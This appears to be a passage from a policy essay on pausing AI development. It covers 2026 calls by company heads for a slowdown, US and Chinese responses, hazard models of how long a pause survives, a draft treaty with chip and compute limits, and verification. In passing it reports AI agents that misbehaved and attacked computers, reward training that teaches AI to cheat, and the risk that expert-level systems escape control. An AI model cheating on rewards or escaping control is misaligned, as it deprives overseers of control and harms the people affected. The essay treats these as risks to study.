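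Coe and Vaynman found that in arms control, inspectors who can detect cheating also learn things that help a rival. Evaluators from an independent organisation could ease this problem because they are not rivals. This would be harder to do between countries, since China and the United States might not agree on who counts as independent.

The second step is for companies in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would be legally difficult, and Amodei wants governments to help. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, welcomed the idea of federal standards but thought companies could start without new laws or an exemption from competition law.

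The third step is coordination with authoritarian governments, above all China's. Here Amodei sets out a ladder of possible agreements, from easier to harder:

- A ban on a few obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons.
- Tests of new models before release for dangers such as cyberattacks, possibly through a global standards body.
- A speed limit on recursive self-improvement.

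A full pause would be harder than any of these. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that he believes people can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

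Amodei argues for the speed limit on the grounds that a country gives up little strategic advantage by slowing from extremely fast to somewhat fast progress. He compares it to Cold War treaties that capped missiles but left each side with its deterrent. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because a few extra missiles add little to a deterrent, while a small lead in self-improving AI might keep growing.

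The other companies reacted quickly. Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace frontier AI development and said OpenAI would admit outside evaluators too, according to Berkowitz's *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (2026). Musk, whose data centres have Anthropic as a major customer, wrote, "Dario is right". Google's AI leaders agreed within a day as well, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*.

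In September 2026, something close to Grace's thought experiment about four company heads happened, although they were agreeing on a slowdown rather than a pause. They next had to persuade Donald Trump and Xi Jinping.

### How the governments answered

On 14 September, two days after the essay, both governments dismissed the idea. Forlini (2026), in *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting*, reports that Trump posted that the only guardrail the country needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT" and that "Whoever wins AI, wins!" Guo Jiakun, a spokesman for China's foreign ministry, called the American discussion "fear-mongering" that would hinder sound global governance.

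Trump's slogan describes a winner-takes-all race with a large prize and leaves out the chance of disaster. A leader who sees AI this way will race even if his rival is willing to stop.

Trump and Xi met in Washington later that month for a three-day summit. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that when it ended on 26 September, their governments announced that they would set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents. The channel places no limits on AI, but it could help if an AI agent from one country attacks computers in the other. A government that can ask what happened is less likely to mistake an accident for a deliberate attack.

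At home, Trump chose voluntary rules. On 29 September, he and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Amodei later noted that the accord encouraged steps similar to his embedded evaluators. Axios described the terms more critically as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026).

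The American government could have done more. Earlier in the summer, Anthropic had suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and officials had made OpenAI delay the full release of another, as Nolan reported in July. These measures restricted who could use finished models and did not stop the companies from training new ones. But they showed that the government can make a leading company hold back a model at short notice.

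Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in major military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) includes only his account of the agreement, and he did not describe any way to check compliance. He also said that the agreement had nothing to do with competition and that American laboratories needed to keep their lead.

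The understanding is closest to the lowest rung of Amodei's ladder, since it concerns one dangerous use of AI. It doesn't slow AI development, because both countries could comply fully while building more capable systems as fast as they liked. It might still help if it gives officials practice in reaching agreements on AI.

### Who would gain from a slowdown?

Many critics distrusted the proposal because of who was making it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous. But he points out that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and asks whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself at all. The venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya thought Amodei was arguing for an end to open-source AI, which anyone can download and modify, and for concentrating enormous power in Anthropic.

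It is hard to judge the companies' motives from the proposal itself, because a company in the lead would benefit from freezing the race whether or not it feared AI. The companies' actions are slightly better evidence. They gave up weeks of training, and Altman said that OpenAI would delay its sale of shares because of safety concerns. AI stocks fell after the calls for a slowdown, so the companies' public position was not obviously good for business. But a reputation for safety may help a company win customers and influence regulators, and Amodei says it helps Anthropic recruit.

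Rules that let only a few approved companies build the most capable AI would protect those companies from competition, whatever anyone's motives and even if the rules were necessary. Kanchwala reports in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* that Altman raised a similar concern, warning against both losing control of AI and leaving it to a small number of organisations. Altman also said that pacing does not mean stopping. The objection about power is stronger against limits on who may build AI than against the first step of Amodei's plan, because independent evaluators take some power away from the companies they watch.

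In China, many saw the calls for a slowdown as another attempt to preserve an American lead. Forlini quotes George Chen, of the consultancy The Asia Group, as saying that Xi sees AI as a once-in-a-lifetime chance to change the balance of technological power. A professor at the University of Hong Kong called Amodei's essay "self-serving editorializing" that came just as Chinese models were catching up.

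The Chinese critics have a point, because Amodei himself promises that a coordinated strategy would give companies time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI", and he also wants to keep advanced chips from China. That would leave China behind, with little reason to agree unless it gets something in return. Amodei's argument that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first also resembles what Tan calls the saviour premium, since each side may think its own AI would be the safer one to build first.

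Other critics think the proposals are too weak. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts, rather than argues, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. If that assumption is wrong, slowing the race slightly may not change the outcome.

### Words and pace

By the end of November, the heads of both companies were proposing limits on AI itself. In his second essay, Amodei outlined a law based on five principles:

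- Companies would have to assess the risks of their models.
- Companies would have to accept testing and audits.
- Independent evaluators would work inside the companies.
- Speed limits would prevent full recursive self-improvement.
- The law would pace the frontier as a whole.

On the same day, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposes limiting how capable superintelligence becomes compared with people. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they want the laboratories to agree on these limits and to have safeguards in place before each increase in capability.

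The limits would rise over time, and Altman and Brockman also consider it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". The education technology writer Stephen Downes concludes in *People must remain in control of the future* (2026) that this is a fancy way of saying there are no limits. He is right if companies can raise the limits whenever they feel ready, but too harsh if they really have to prove that their safeguards work before each increase.

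Knowing whether AI development is slowing requires measuring its speed. In November, OpenAI published a record of its models' pretraining loss. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and the loss is lower when it predicts better. A related measure, perplexity, is roughly the number of equally likely options the model is choosing between when it predicts the next piece of text, so a model with a perplexity of 2 is as uncertain as someone guessing a coin toss.

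METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, analysed these figures in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026). It calculated that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. The usual scaling laws, which relate a model's loss to the computing power and data used to train it, would have suggested that the decline would slow.

Company halts are small compared with an acceleration of this size. If a company improves seven times as fast as it used to but stops completely for six weeks of the year, it still improves about 6.2 times as fast as before over the whole year. It would have to stop for about 45 weeks to return to its old pace. Waiting 14 days before using each new model would make little difference unless the company produced new models very often.

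METR's figure doesn't prove that the calls for restraint had no effect, because it covers months before the calls as well as after them and comes from one company's predictions of one kind of text. OpenAI might have gone even faster without its two halts. Measuring a slowdown requires a comparison with what would otherwise have happened, which nobody can observe directly. But if companies are slowing down by less than AI is speeding up, safety researchers will have less time for each advance than they had in 2025.

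In December, OpenAI and Anthropic were both publishing data on how fast their models improve, but they had not agreed on what to measure or on what rate of improvement should make them slow down. Digital Journal's *OpenAI and Anthropic unveil AI speedometers but no brakes* (2026) and Euronews' *Who decides when AI should slow down?* (2026) reported this on 8 December. Publishing the data is progress, since no company had done it before. But without a common measure, each company can choose the one that makes its progress look slowest, and without a common threshold, no company can accuse a rival of breaking a rule by speeding up.

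Laws could settle both questions, but they take time. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. If AI is now improving several times faster than when legislators began to study it, a rule that takes two years to pass may limit systems that nobody builds anymore.

### How far has humanity got?

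Of the four conditions for a slowdown, humanity has done best at noticing the danger. The agents misbehaved while they were still weak enough for people to contain, and their makers told the public about it. This early warning may not have been pure luck, because both companies traced part of the problem to a training method that rewards an AI for its results, which can teach it to cheat. Other species that train AI by reward may see similar failures and get a similar warning.

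A warning helps only if the right people believe it. The engineers who watched the agents were alarmed, but within days of the company heads' call for a slowdown, Trump said that nothing Amodei had said would stop America's progress. People can also disagree about whether a company's models have become dangerous enough to require a pause. OpenAI had promised to pause development if its models reached a level of danger that it calls "critical". Several outside experts thought the agents' attacks might have reached that level, but as of July the company had not confirmed it.

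Humanity is stuck on whether it wants to slow down. The powers on planet B all wanted to wait but could not trust one another, whereas the two governments that matter most on Earth have not said that they want to wait. Most of the company heads want to go slower but not to stop, and some of their reasons are good. Amodei's father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and many people will die of diseases that AI might help to cure sooner. Digital Journal has also carried a report that Amodei backs a global pause if China is included. If so, he may object less to a pause than to pausing alone, as a player in an assurance game would.

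Tan's prediction that warning shots would not stop a race has so far held for governments but only partly for companies. The incidents led OpenAI and Anthropic to halt some training and accept closer supervision, but did not lead either country to offer the other a limit on development. The incidents were mild, though, and a worse one might have a different effect.

Nobody has tested compliance yet, since there is no agreement to slow down. The six companies in the White House accord signed voluntarily, and no Chinese company has made a matching promise to American ones. The evaluators inside Anthropic are a start on verification, but they cannot see what its rivals are doing.

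The halts have also been far too short. Amodei hopes for an extra year or two, but the companies have stopped only some of their training, for a few weeks at a time. The biologists who gave up recombinant DNA experiments in 1974 stopped for only about seven months, even though they had much less money at stake and no military rival to fear.

We can't estimate what share of civilizations succeed from one unfinished case, but it suggests where one with rival powers might fail. Humanity noticed a danger and many experts called for restraint, but within months the two strongest powers had rejected the idea. A species much better than humans at predicting what AI will do could still get no further. Humanity's situation could change quickly, because Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

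## How long could a pause last?

An agreement to stop developing AI can end in many ways. A member may cheat or withdraw, or somebody outside the agreement may catch up. The chance per year that a pause still in force breaks down is its hazard rate. If the hazard stays at *λ*, the chance that the pause survives for *T* years is

*S*(*T*) = exp(−*λT*).

At a hazard of 1% a year, a pause has about a 61% chance of lasting 50 years and a 0.7% chance of lasting 500. If the hazard changes over time, the sum of the yearly hazards replaces *λT*. The table gives the chance of survival for three hypothetical pauses. Nobody knows the real hazard for AI. Past arms treaties have lasted from a few years to more than half a century, but they are only a loose guide.

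| Years | Hazard stays at 1% | Starts at 1% and doubles every ten years | Starts at 5% and halves every ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 87% | 70% |
| 30 | 74% | 36% | 53% |
| 50 | 61% | 1% | 50% |
| 100 | 37% | Almost 0% | 49% |
| 500 | 0.7% | Almost 0% | 49% |

Over long periods, whether the hazard rises or falls matters more than where it starts. The third pause starts with five times the hazard of the others, but because its hazard falls over time, almost half of such pauses never end. If the hazard instead doubles every ten years, half of all pauses fail within about 25 years, and halving the starting hazard would extend that to only about 34 years.

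### Why the hazard might rise

As dangerous AI becomes cheaper to build, more actors can build it. Barnett (2026) cites estimates in *The Closing Window* that better algorithms reduce the computing needed to reach a given level of AI capability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Suppose a dangerous model takes 100,000 chips to train when a pause begins, and inspectors cannot find groups of 16 chips or fewer. If algorithms kept improving by a factor of 3 a year, 16 chips would be enough after about eight years, or just over two years at a factor of 60. A pause would presumably slow this progress, but Barnett thinks governments would have to restrict AI research itself to restrain AI for more than a few months.

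Chips also spread despite American restrictions. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) reports that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China, which is about a million chips at roughly 1.5 kilowatts each, including cooling. If China joined an agreement, its government would help count chips, so fewer might go missing. But Barnett warns that governments expecting a ban might stockpile chips beforehand, or refuse to let anyone count the ones in military data centres.

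Leaders change too. In fifty years the United States would hold at least twelve presidential elections, and any winner might withdraw from the agreement. The people who had feared early AI systems would retire, and if the pause had worked, their successors would not have lived through an AI disaster.

Barnett considers some political problems reversible, including a refusal to admit inspectors, weak penalties and lobbying by AI companies. He considers some technical changes almost impossible to reverse, because people cannot unlearn an algorithm. A country also cannot prove that it has deleted a dangerous model, since developers save many copies during training and even the largest openly available models take up only about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. A model that took 100,000 chips to train may run on a few, so a pause that begins after somebody has trained such a model starts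 with a higher hazard. Since political changes can raise or lower the hazard and these technical changes only raise it, the hazard seems more likely to rise than to fall.

### Chips that pile up

The hazard can rise even if no country improves its AI. In the main example from *Agreements Have a Clock*, two countries pause when one is six months behind the other. If the follower secretly resumed on the first day, it would take 12 months to catch up, because it has been copying most of its progress from the leader and would have less to copy as the gap closed. The leader would have those 12 months to discover the cheating and respond.

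But both countries keep adding chips for permitted uses, and in the example their computing power doubles every six months. A follower that resumed development one year into the pause would catch up in 8.6 months, while one that resumed after two years would need only 5.7 months. Each country therefore has to pay for increasingly close monitoring, until the monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth. With the paper's illustrative payoffs, this happens after 18.9 months. If monitoring costs half as much, cooperation remains possible for 31.8 months, and if it costs twice as much, the agreement cannot start.

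These dates depend on invented payoffs, so they are not forecasts. But how fast chips accumulate makes a large difference. If computing power doubles every three months, 18.9 months falls to 10.9. An agreement that slowed chip production would presumably last longer, but it would also give up more of the benefits of existing AI.

The extra chips also make the end of a pause more dangerous. The paper assumes that research speed grows with the square root of computing power. Five years of doubling every six months would multiply computing power by about 1,000 and research speed by 32. In the model, AI developed at full speed without a pause takes 18 months to go from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field. By the same formulas, that step would take about one month after a five-year pause.

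*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) notes that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has warned of such a rapid restart, and that Bostrom lists unused computing power among the ways a pause can backfire. The paper also finds that speed can help, because a developer that moves quickly through the dangerous levels spends less time at each. By its calculation, even a pause that teaches nothing can reduce the total risk if it starts early enough, while a later one adds to it. This assumes that each improvement is equally dangerous however fast it comes, which is hard to believe. If a change took one month instead of 18, people would have far less time to notice mistakes. An agreement would be safer if it also limited the speed of development after the pause.

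### What keeps the hazard down

Advanced chips are among the hardest things humans make. Barnett points out that a few factories produce almost all the best AI chips, using machines and memory from a handful of suppliers. New ways of making chips have taken decades to mature. A government that left an agreement could use the chips it already had, but might struggle to get more.

The biggest data centres are also hard to hide, and a government that starts a secret project has to staff it. Barnett thinks so few researchers can advance the most capable AI that others might notice if the best of them disappeared into a secret programme.

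Penalties lower the hazard by making cheating less attractive. They might include sanctions, loss of access to chips and, in extreme cases, military attack. Barnett thinks leaders worried enough to stop their own AI development would probably be worried enough to punish others. This is plausible when the violator is a small country, but much less so when it has nuclear weapons, as the United States and China do.

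### A draft agreement

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute draft a treaty based on these advantages in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They want a halt that could last for decades.

The United States and China would lead the agreement and recruit other countries. They would form a council in which each had a veto, with a technical body beneath it. Scher and colleagues estimate that a pause by the United States alone might gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up. They think a pause by both countries would last perhaps a couple of years before another party caught up, unless the two countries enforced it worldwide.

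Members would then have 120 days to find their AI chips. Any connected group of chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared site open to inspection. Members would list the chips, update the list every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any. A broken chip would count as working until inspectors certified its destruction. Inspectors would also follow new chips from the factory to the data centre, and any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

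The next step limits the number of floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps, used in training. Developers could freely do training runs of up to 10²² operations. Between 10²² and 10²⁴, they would have to submit their code and data, use only approved methods, and get written permission from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. The draft bans larger runs. This limit is strict, since the Chinese company DeepSeek had already used about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train its V3 model. Models that existed before the agreement would stay in use, but nobody could give them more than 10²³ operations of further training.

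The limit on chips makes the limit on training harder to evade. Sixteen H100s would take about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴, so a hidden cluster of that size could not easily do a banned run. But if algorithms improved by a factor of three a year, then after three years the same chips could do the equivalent of that two-year run in one month. The draft therefore also bans research that would make general AI more capable or undermine the monitoring. Governments would check compliance by interviewing researchers, protecting whistleblowers and using ordinary spying. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the banned work.

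Enforcement begins with diplomacy, export controls and sanctions. If those fail, members may disrupt a dangerous project by other means. The restrictions could end once researchers had been solving alignment problems for years and broadly agreed that their methods worked, and the world had strong controls on misuse.

The draft's numbers are guesses, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge. A bigger problem is that it has to start early. In November 2025, they thought the draft would be enough if governments adopted it then, but that advances in AI could weaken it. In 2026, AI systems did a growing share of the work of improving AI. Barnett warns that rules for human researchers will achieve much less once AI can do the research, especially if it needs only a few chips.

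### Checking what nobody wants to show

Nuclear inspectors check whether a country's declarations are correct and whether they are complete, a distinction that *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) takes from the International Atomic Energy Agency. For AI, a declaration is correct if the chips in a known data centre are doing only what their owner says, and complete if there are no other data centres.

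Inspectors can easily check that they have found all the large data centres, but checking for small ones is difficult. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find a data centre equivalent to 10,000 H100s. They are unsure about one equivalent to 1,000, and think one equivalent to fewer than 100 might be quite difficult to find. If a dangerous training run takes tens of thousands of chips, inspectors can miss many small sites without much harm. As algorithms improve, the same run will take fewer chips, so the missed sites will matter more.

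Checking correctness involves the trade-off that Coe and Vaynman found in arms control, because an inspector who can see what a chip is doing may also see secrets. Cryptography might avoid this, since a computer can in principle prove that it ran a certain program without revealing the data. But *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that earlier methods do not hide the design of the AI model, which companies often guard closely. Chips could also have built-in monitoring, but Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that a version able to resist a capable government would take two to five years to develop, plus time to install it. Until then, inspectors would need regular access to the chips. Barnett suggests that, as a last resort, countries could switch off their chips and let rivals confirm it. This would protect their secrets, but they would lose the use of existing AI.

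The amount of computation is also only a rough measure of danger. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says that an ideal agreement might judge each system by the evidence that it is safe, but nobody yet understands AI safety well enough to write such rules. In *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, Leicht and Singer (2026) say that the science of verification is at an early stage and that it is not yet clear what is technically possible.

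Inspectors may not need to catch every violation. Wagman (2026) argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that perfect verification is impossible, and that the aim should be to make cheating risky and expensive enough that governments prefer to comply. In the main example of *Agreements Have a Clock*, a 32% chance of catching a violation in time is enough to deter a country, given the payoffs the paper assumes.

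However, a leader who cheats anyway succeeds 68% of the time. Suppose that once every 30 years, on average, some leader is too reckless or too confident for the penalty to deter. That alone would create a more than 2% chance of successful cheating each year. A civilization that wants a pause to last for generations therefore needs monitoring that also catches the cheats it fails to deter.

### Permanent second place

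A country may also openly leave an agreement because it dislikes the position the agreement keeps it in. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib (2026) argue that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. They conclude that the United States should be ready to threaten throttling to get a mutual deal.

*Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) estimates that the United States has about nine times as much AI computing power as China. An agreement that froze that ratio would give China a reason to leave, and that reason would grow stronger as AI became more valuable. In the state-run Global Times, *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) quotes experts who already suspect that both sides of the American debate want to keep China behind.

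In the main example in *Agreements Have a Clock*, each country expects to control half of the future if both race, and cooperation remains possible for 18.9 months. If the leader expects 60% instead, the follower gains less from cooperating, and cooperation remains possible for only 2.9 months. This seems to support Goldstein and Salib. But making the countries more equal in computing power also shortens the agreement, because a follower with more chips can catch up faster. With equal computing power, the follower needs only 4.4 months to close a six-month gap, and the agreement cannot start unless monitoring becomes cheaper.

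A lasting agreement may therefore have to share the benefits of AI fairly evenly without giving the laggard a better chance of breaking out. The leader could offer money, medicines or access to AI services instead of chips. China might not value such promises much, since the United States could break them at any time.

Threats may be better at starting a pause than at making it last. They might persuade China to sign, but they would also give it a stronger reason to build its own chip industry. If it succeeded, chip production would be less concentrated, and concentrated production is one of the main things that would keep the risk of the pause ending low.

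### Will somebody build it eventually?

Bostrom's technological completion conjecture suggests that no pause can last forever. Under this conjecture, people will eventually gain every important capability that some possible technology could provide, unless scientific and technological development effectively stops.

In the hazard model, the conjecture that a pause will end if the civilization lasts long enough is true whenever the hazard is constant or rising, because the pause's chance of survival shrinks towards zero. It is false for the pause whose hazard halves every ten years, since 49% of such pauses never end. Applied to AI, the conjecture amounts to a prediction that the hazard will not fall fast enough, for long enough, to give a pause a chance of never ending.

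A pause may become harder to maintain over time because it stops only one branch of technology. Chipmaking, mathematics and brain science may continue and make AI easier to build. The minimum computing power needed for a dangerous AI is probably similar on every planet, because it depends on mathematics rather than history. On Earth, good chips happen to be very difficult to make, which gives inspectors something to count, but that advantage may not last for centuries.

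The hazard might still fall if people got used to living without advanced AI and came to see building it as unthinkable. A civilization could also stop all technological development, a case the conjecture explicitly leaves out, but that would mean giving up far more than pausing AI would.

The conjecture, however, includes no date or order of events. It would fit a species that paused for 80 years and then built superintelligence carefully, as well as one that raced and lost control after eight years.

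### Outlasting the safety work

A pause can therefore end and still succeed, as long as it outlasts the safety work. If that work takes 30 years, the table shows a 74% chance that a pause with a steady hazard lasts long enough, and a 36% chance for one with a rising hazard.

Nobody knows how long the work will take, though. If 10, 30 and 100 years are equally likely, averaging the rows of the table gives a pause a 67% chance of success with a steady hazard, 41% with a rising one and 57% with a falling one. With a rising hazard, about 70% of the successes come from cases where the work takes ten years, and almost none from cases where it takes 100. A civilization facing a rising hazard therefore gains more by speeding up its safety research than by planning for a very long pause.

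It may also be unclear when the work is finished. A treaty can require broad scientific agreement before development resumes, but each capable actor will form its own opinion. The most optimistic actor may decide after 15 years that its methods are good enough and resume, while everyone else thinks the work needs 30.

Safety research may also need stronger AI than the pause allows. Amodei made this point about the models of 2023. If safety researchers soon run out of things to learn from existing systems, extending the pause gives it more time to break down without bringing them closer to a solution.

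One response is to stop later, when AI might be able to help with the research during the pause. The AI Futures Project's Plan A, as *Agreements Have a Clock* describes it, would have the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race, pause when AI reaches the level of top human experts in 2035, and restart in 2040. Scher and colleagues would stop before AI can automate AI research. They doubt that early human-level systems could solve the problem quickly, and point out that more capable ones would be more dangerous to rely on. The AI systems used for the research would have to be trustworthy already, or people would need a way to get useful work out of them without trusting them.

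In the hazard model, if the hazard is steady, the chance that either plan's pause lasts long enough depends only on the hazard multiplied by the length of the work. If present AI would need 50 years of research at a hazard of 1% a year, and expert-level AI would need five years at 10%, either pause has a 61% chance of lasting long enough. If both hazards double every ten years, the short pause has a 55% chance and the long one has a 1% chance. But this comparison leaves out the risk that the expert-level systems will escape control, and Barnett's argument about deletion means that nobody could be sure of getting rid of them if the plan went wrong.

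The benefit of a pause also depends on who learns from it. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, two countries that race to build AI face an 80% chance of catastrophe. If both first pause for two years and continue their safety research, the chance falls to 7%, provided that the first to finish can prevent any danger from the other's AI. If the other country also finishes its AI, having learned half as fast, the chance is 79%.

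If researchers can learn only by studying slightly stronger systems, a civilization could alternate short pauses with small increases in capability. No single pause would then have to last for decades. But the parties would have to agree on every increase, and each time they resumed development, one of them might refuse to pause again.

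## Would a civilization under one government find it easier?

Planet A's council closed its large computing centres with a single decision. It did not have to trust a rival government, share the benefits of AI with one that had fallen behind, or let foreign inspectors into its laboratories. Pauses could be much more common than human history suggests if many species unite under one government before they can build advanced AI, and if those governments would want to stop and could keep to their decision.

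### What a singleton could do

*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". It can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control the major features of its territory, such as taxes and borders. A singleton could be a world dictatorship or a democratic world republic whose citizens disagree about almost everything. Bostrom also includes a moral code that spreads because its followers treat one another better than they treat outsiders. He lists a superintelligent machine that nobody can oppose as well, but it would come too late to help with a pause because somebody would have to build it first.

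In the earlier example of two rival powers, each had to be fairly sure the other would pause before it had reason to pause itself. A single government has no rival to guess about, but it still has to think the danger is serious. If the payoffs are again 10 for safe AI and 6 for life without AI, the government should hold back whenever it thinks the chance of disaster is above 40%. Below that, it will build unless waiting would make AI safer.

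A single government can also wait. If success is worth 10 and failure is worth 0, and the risk of failure is 30% now but would be 10% after thirty years of safety research, then building now is worth 7 on average and building later is worth 9, minus whatever is lost through the delay. A power with rivals might never get to build if it waited, because one of them could win in the meantime.

Bostrom makes a more general case for unity in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, published in 2019. He compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but there may also be a black one, a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. According to his hypothesis, continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world sufficiently leaves its "semi-anarchic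 default condition". This condition has three features:

- States cannot watch people closely enough to reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing something illegal.
- The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, particularly when national security is at stake.
- People and states have a wide range of motives. Many act largely from self-interest, and a few would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves.

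Bostrom imagines that anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Somebody would have used one, so governments would have needed to watch everybody. In another example, bombs are hard to make but whoever strikes first wins safely. Policing citizens would not help, because the danger comes from governments. With effective global governance, he writes, "the solution becomes trivial", since a world authority could simply prohibit the attack and make its inspections as intrusive as necessary.

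While training a dangerous model takes a large data centre, a world government could probably prevent it with ordinary inspections. If better algorithms later let a few chips do the same job, the government would have to watch a great many people. Bostrom describes a system in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, and software alerts officers to suspicious behaviour. He calculates that this would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1% of the world's output. A unified civilization that rejected such surveillance might be able to pause AI development only while training still required a large data centre.

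Bostrom considers his hypothesis an open question, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He also thinks giving up technological progress altogether would be unrealistic and, if it succeeded, would itself be a catastrophe. He is more sympathetic to giving up particular dangerous lines of research, as an AI pause would.

### How China stopped its fleets

Between 1405 and 1433, China's Ming dynasty sent fleets of hundreds of ships across the Indian Ocean, some much larger than those Columbus later used. The geographer Jared Diamond says the voyages ended because opponents of the fleets won a struggle between two factions at court. In a passage reproduced in Solitary Way's *Jared Diamond* (2006), he says that many countries have taken similar backward steps, but that in unified China one decision stopped the fleets everywhere, leaving no shipyards to show that it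 had been a mistake.

Columbus, by contrast, could ask another ruler when one refused. Diamond recounts in *How to Get Rich* that Columbus failed to win support in Italy, France and Portugal and from two Spanish dukes before he tried the king and queen of Spain, who eventually gave him ships. If six rulers decide independently and each has an 80% chance of refusing, the chance that all six refuse is only 26%. Having several independent governments therefore makes exploration more likely but an AI pause less likely. If six powers decide independently and each is 80% likely to hold back, the chance that all six do is also 26%, compared with 80% for a single government that is equally cautious.

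*Two Paths to Prosperity*, by the economic historians Avner Greif, Joel Mokyr and Guido Tabellini, also connects division with innovation. According to a summary in The Common Reader, *Why Europe got rich, and China didn't*, they argue that European innovators could escape censorship by moving to another country, while China remained centralised and autocratic. Mokyr has also argued that division worked because Europe's scholars shared ideas across borders, so an author banned in one country could still find readers in another. In *Escape from Rome* (2019), the historian Walter Scheidel attributes Europe's later growth to the fact that no empire after Rome reunited most of the continent. On planet A, an AI researcher silenced by the council would have no other country to move to.

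Other historians doubt that political division explains so much. India and Southeast Asia also had many competing states, and neither industrialised first. Kenneth Pomeranz argued in *The Great Divergence* (2000) that Europe owed much of its lead to conveniently located coal and land in the Americas. China was very inventive under the Song dynasty, which ruled most of the country but faced powerful enemies to the north. Diamond thinks China innovated when it broke apart politically or outsiders temporarily took over.

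The Ming case is also weak evidence about restraint, because officials ended the voyages to save money, not to avoid a dangerous technology. The fleets carried envoys and gifts to impress foreign rulers, at great expense, while the Mongols threatened the northern border. The government had also banned private overseas trade in 1371, but merchants smuggled on a large scale until it relaxed the ban in 1567. Ending voyages it paid for was easier than stopping trade that made money for private shipowners. AI also makes money, which could make a ban harder to enforce, although a large data centre is harder to hide than a smuggler's boat.

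A unified government can also reverse its policies quickly. The Yongle emperor began the voyages, his son stopped them in 1424, and his grandson sent one more fleet before they ended for good. Likewise, if planet A's council can halt every laboratory in a day, a later council can reopen them just as fast.

### Did Japan give up the gun?

Portuguese traders brought matchlock guns to Japan in 1543, during a long period of civil war, and Japanese armies were soon using thousands of them. The Tokugawa family won the wars and in 1603 founded the shogunate, a military government that ruled until 1868. It kept the peace, restricted gunmaking and, from the 1630s, tightly limited contact with foreigners.

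Noel Perrin, a professor of English at Dartmouth College, made the story famous in his book *Giving Up the Gun* (1979). He argued that Japan stopped using guns for more than two centuries, partly because samurai thought them less honourable than swords. He believed this proved that people can control technology, according to Dartmouth Alumni Magazine's *a giant step back* (1979).

The shogunate did control gunmakers. *Putting the genie back in the barrel (part 4)*, a blog post by lupusyonderboy that draws on Perrin, describes how the shogunate ordered gunsmiths to move to the town of Nagahama in 1607 and get approval for every sale. The shogunate approved very few orders except its own and paid the gunsmiths even when they made nothing. For most of the eighteenth century, its orders alternated between only 35 large guns one year and 250 small ones the next.

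But Japanese historians reject the claim that guns almost disappeared, as Enomoto (2018) explains in *Giving Up the Gun?* In 1641, villagers in the main parts of the Kumamoto domain owned 2,173 guns. In the Matsumoto domain in 1687, peasants had more than 1,000 guns and samurai had 200. Samurai Archives, an online encyclopedia, cites estimates that Japan had 150,000 to 200,000 guns at any given time. Farmers needed them to protect crops from boars and deer. A 1588 order required peasants to hand over all their weapons, but in practice it mainly stopped them from carrying swords, which became a mark of the samurai class.

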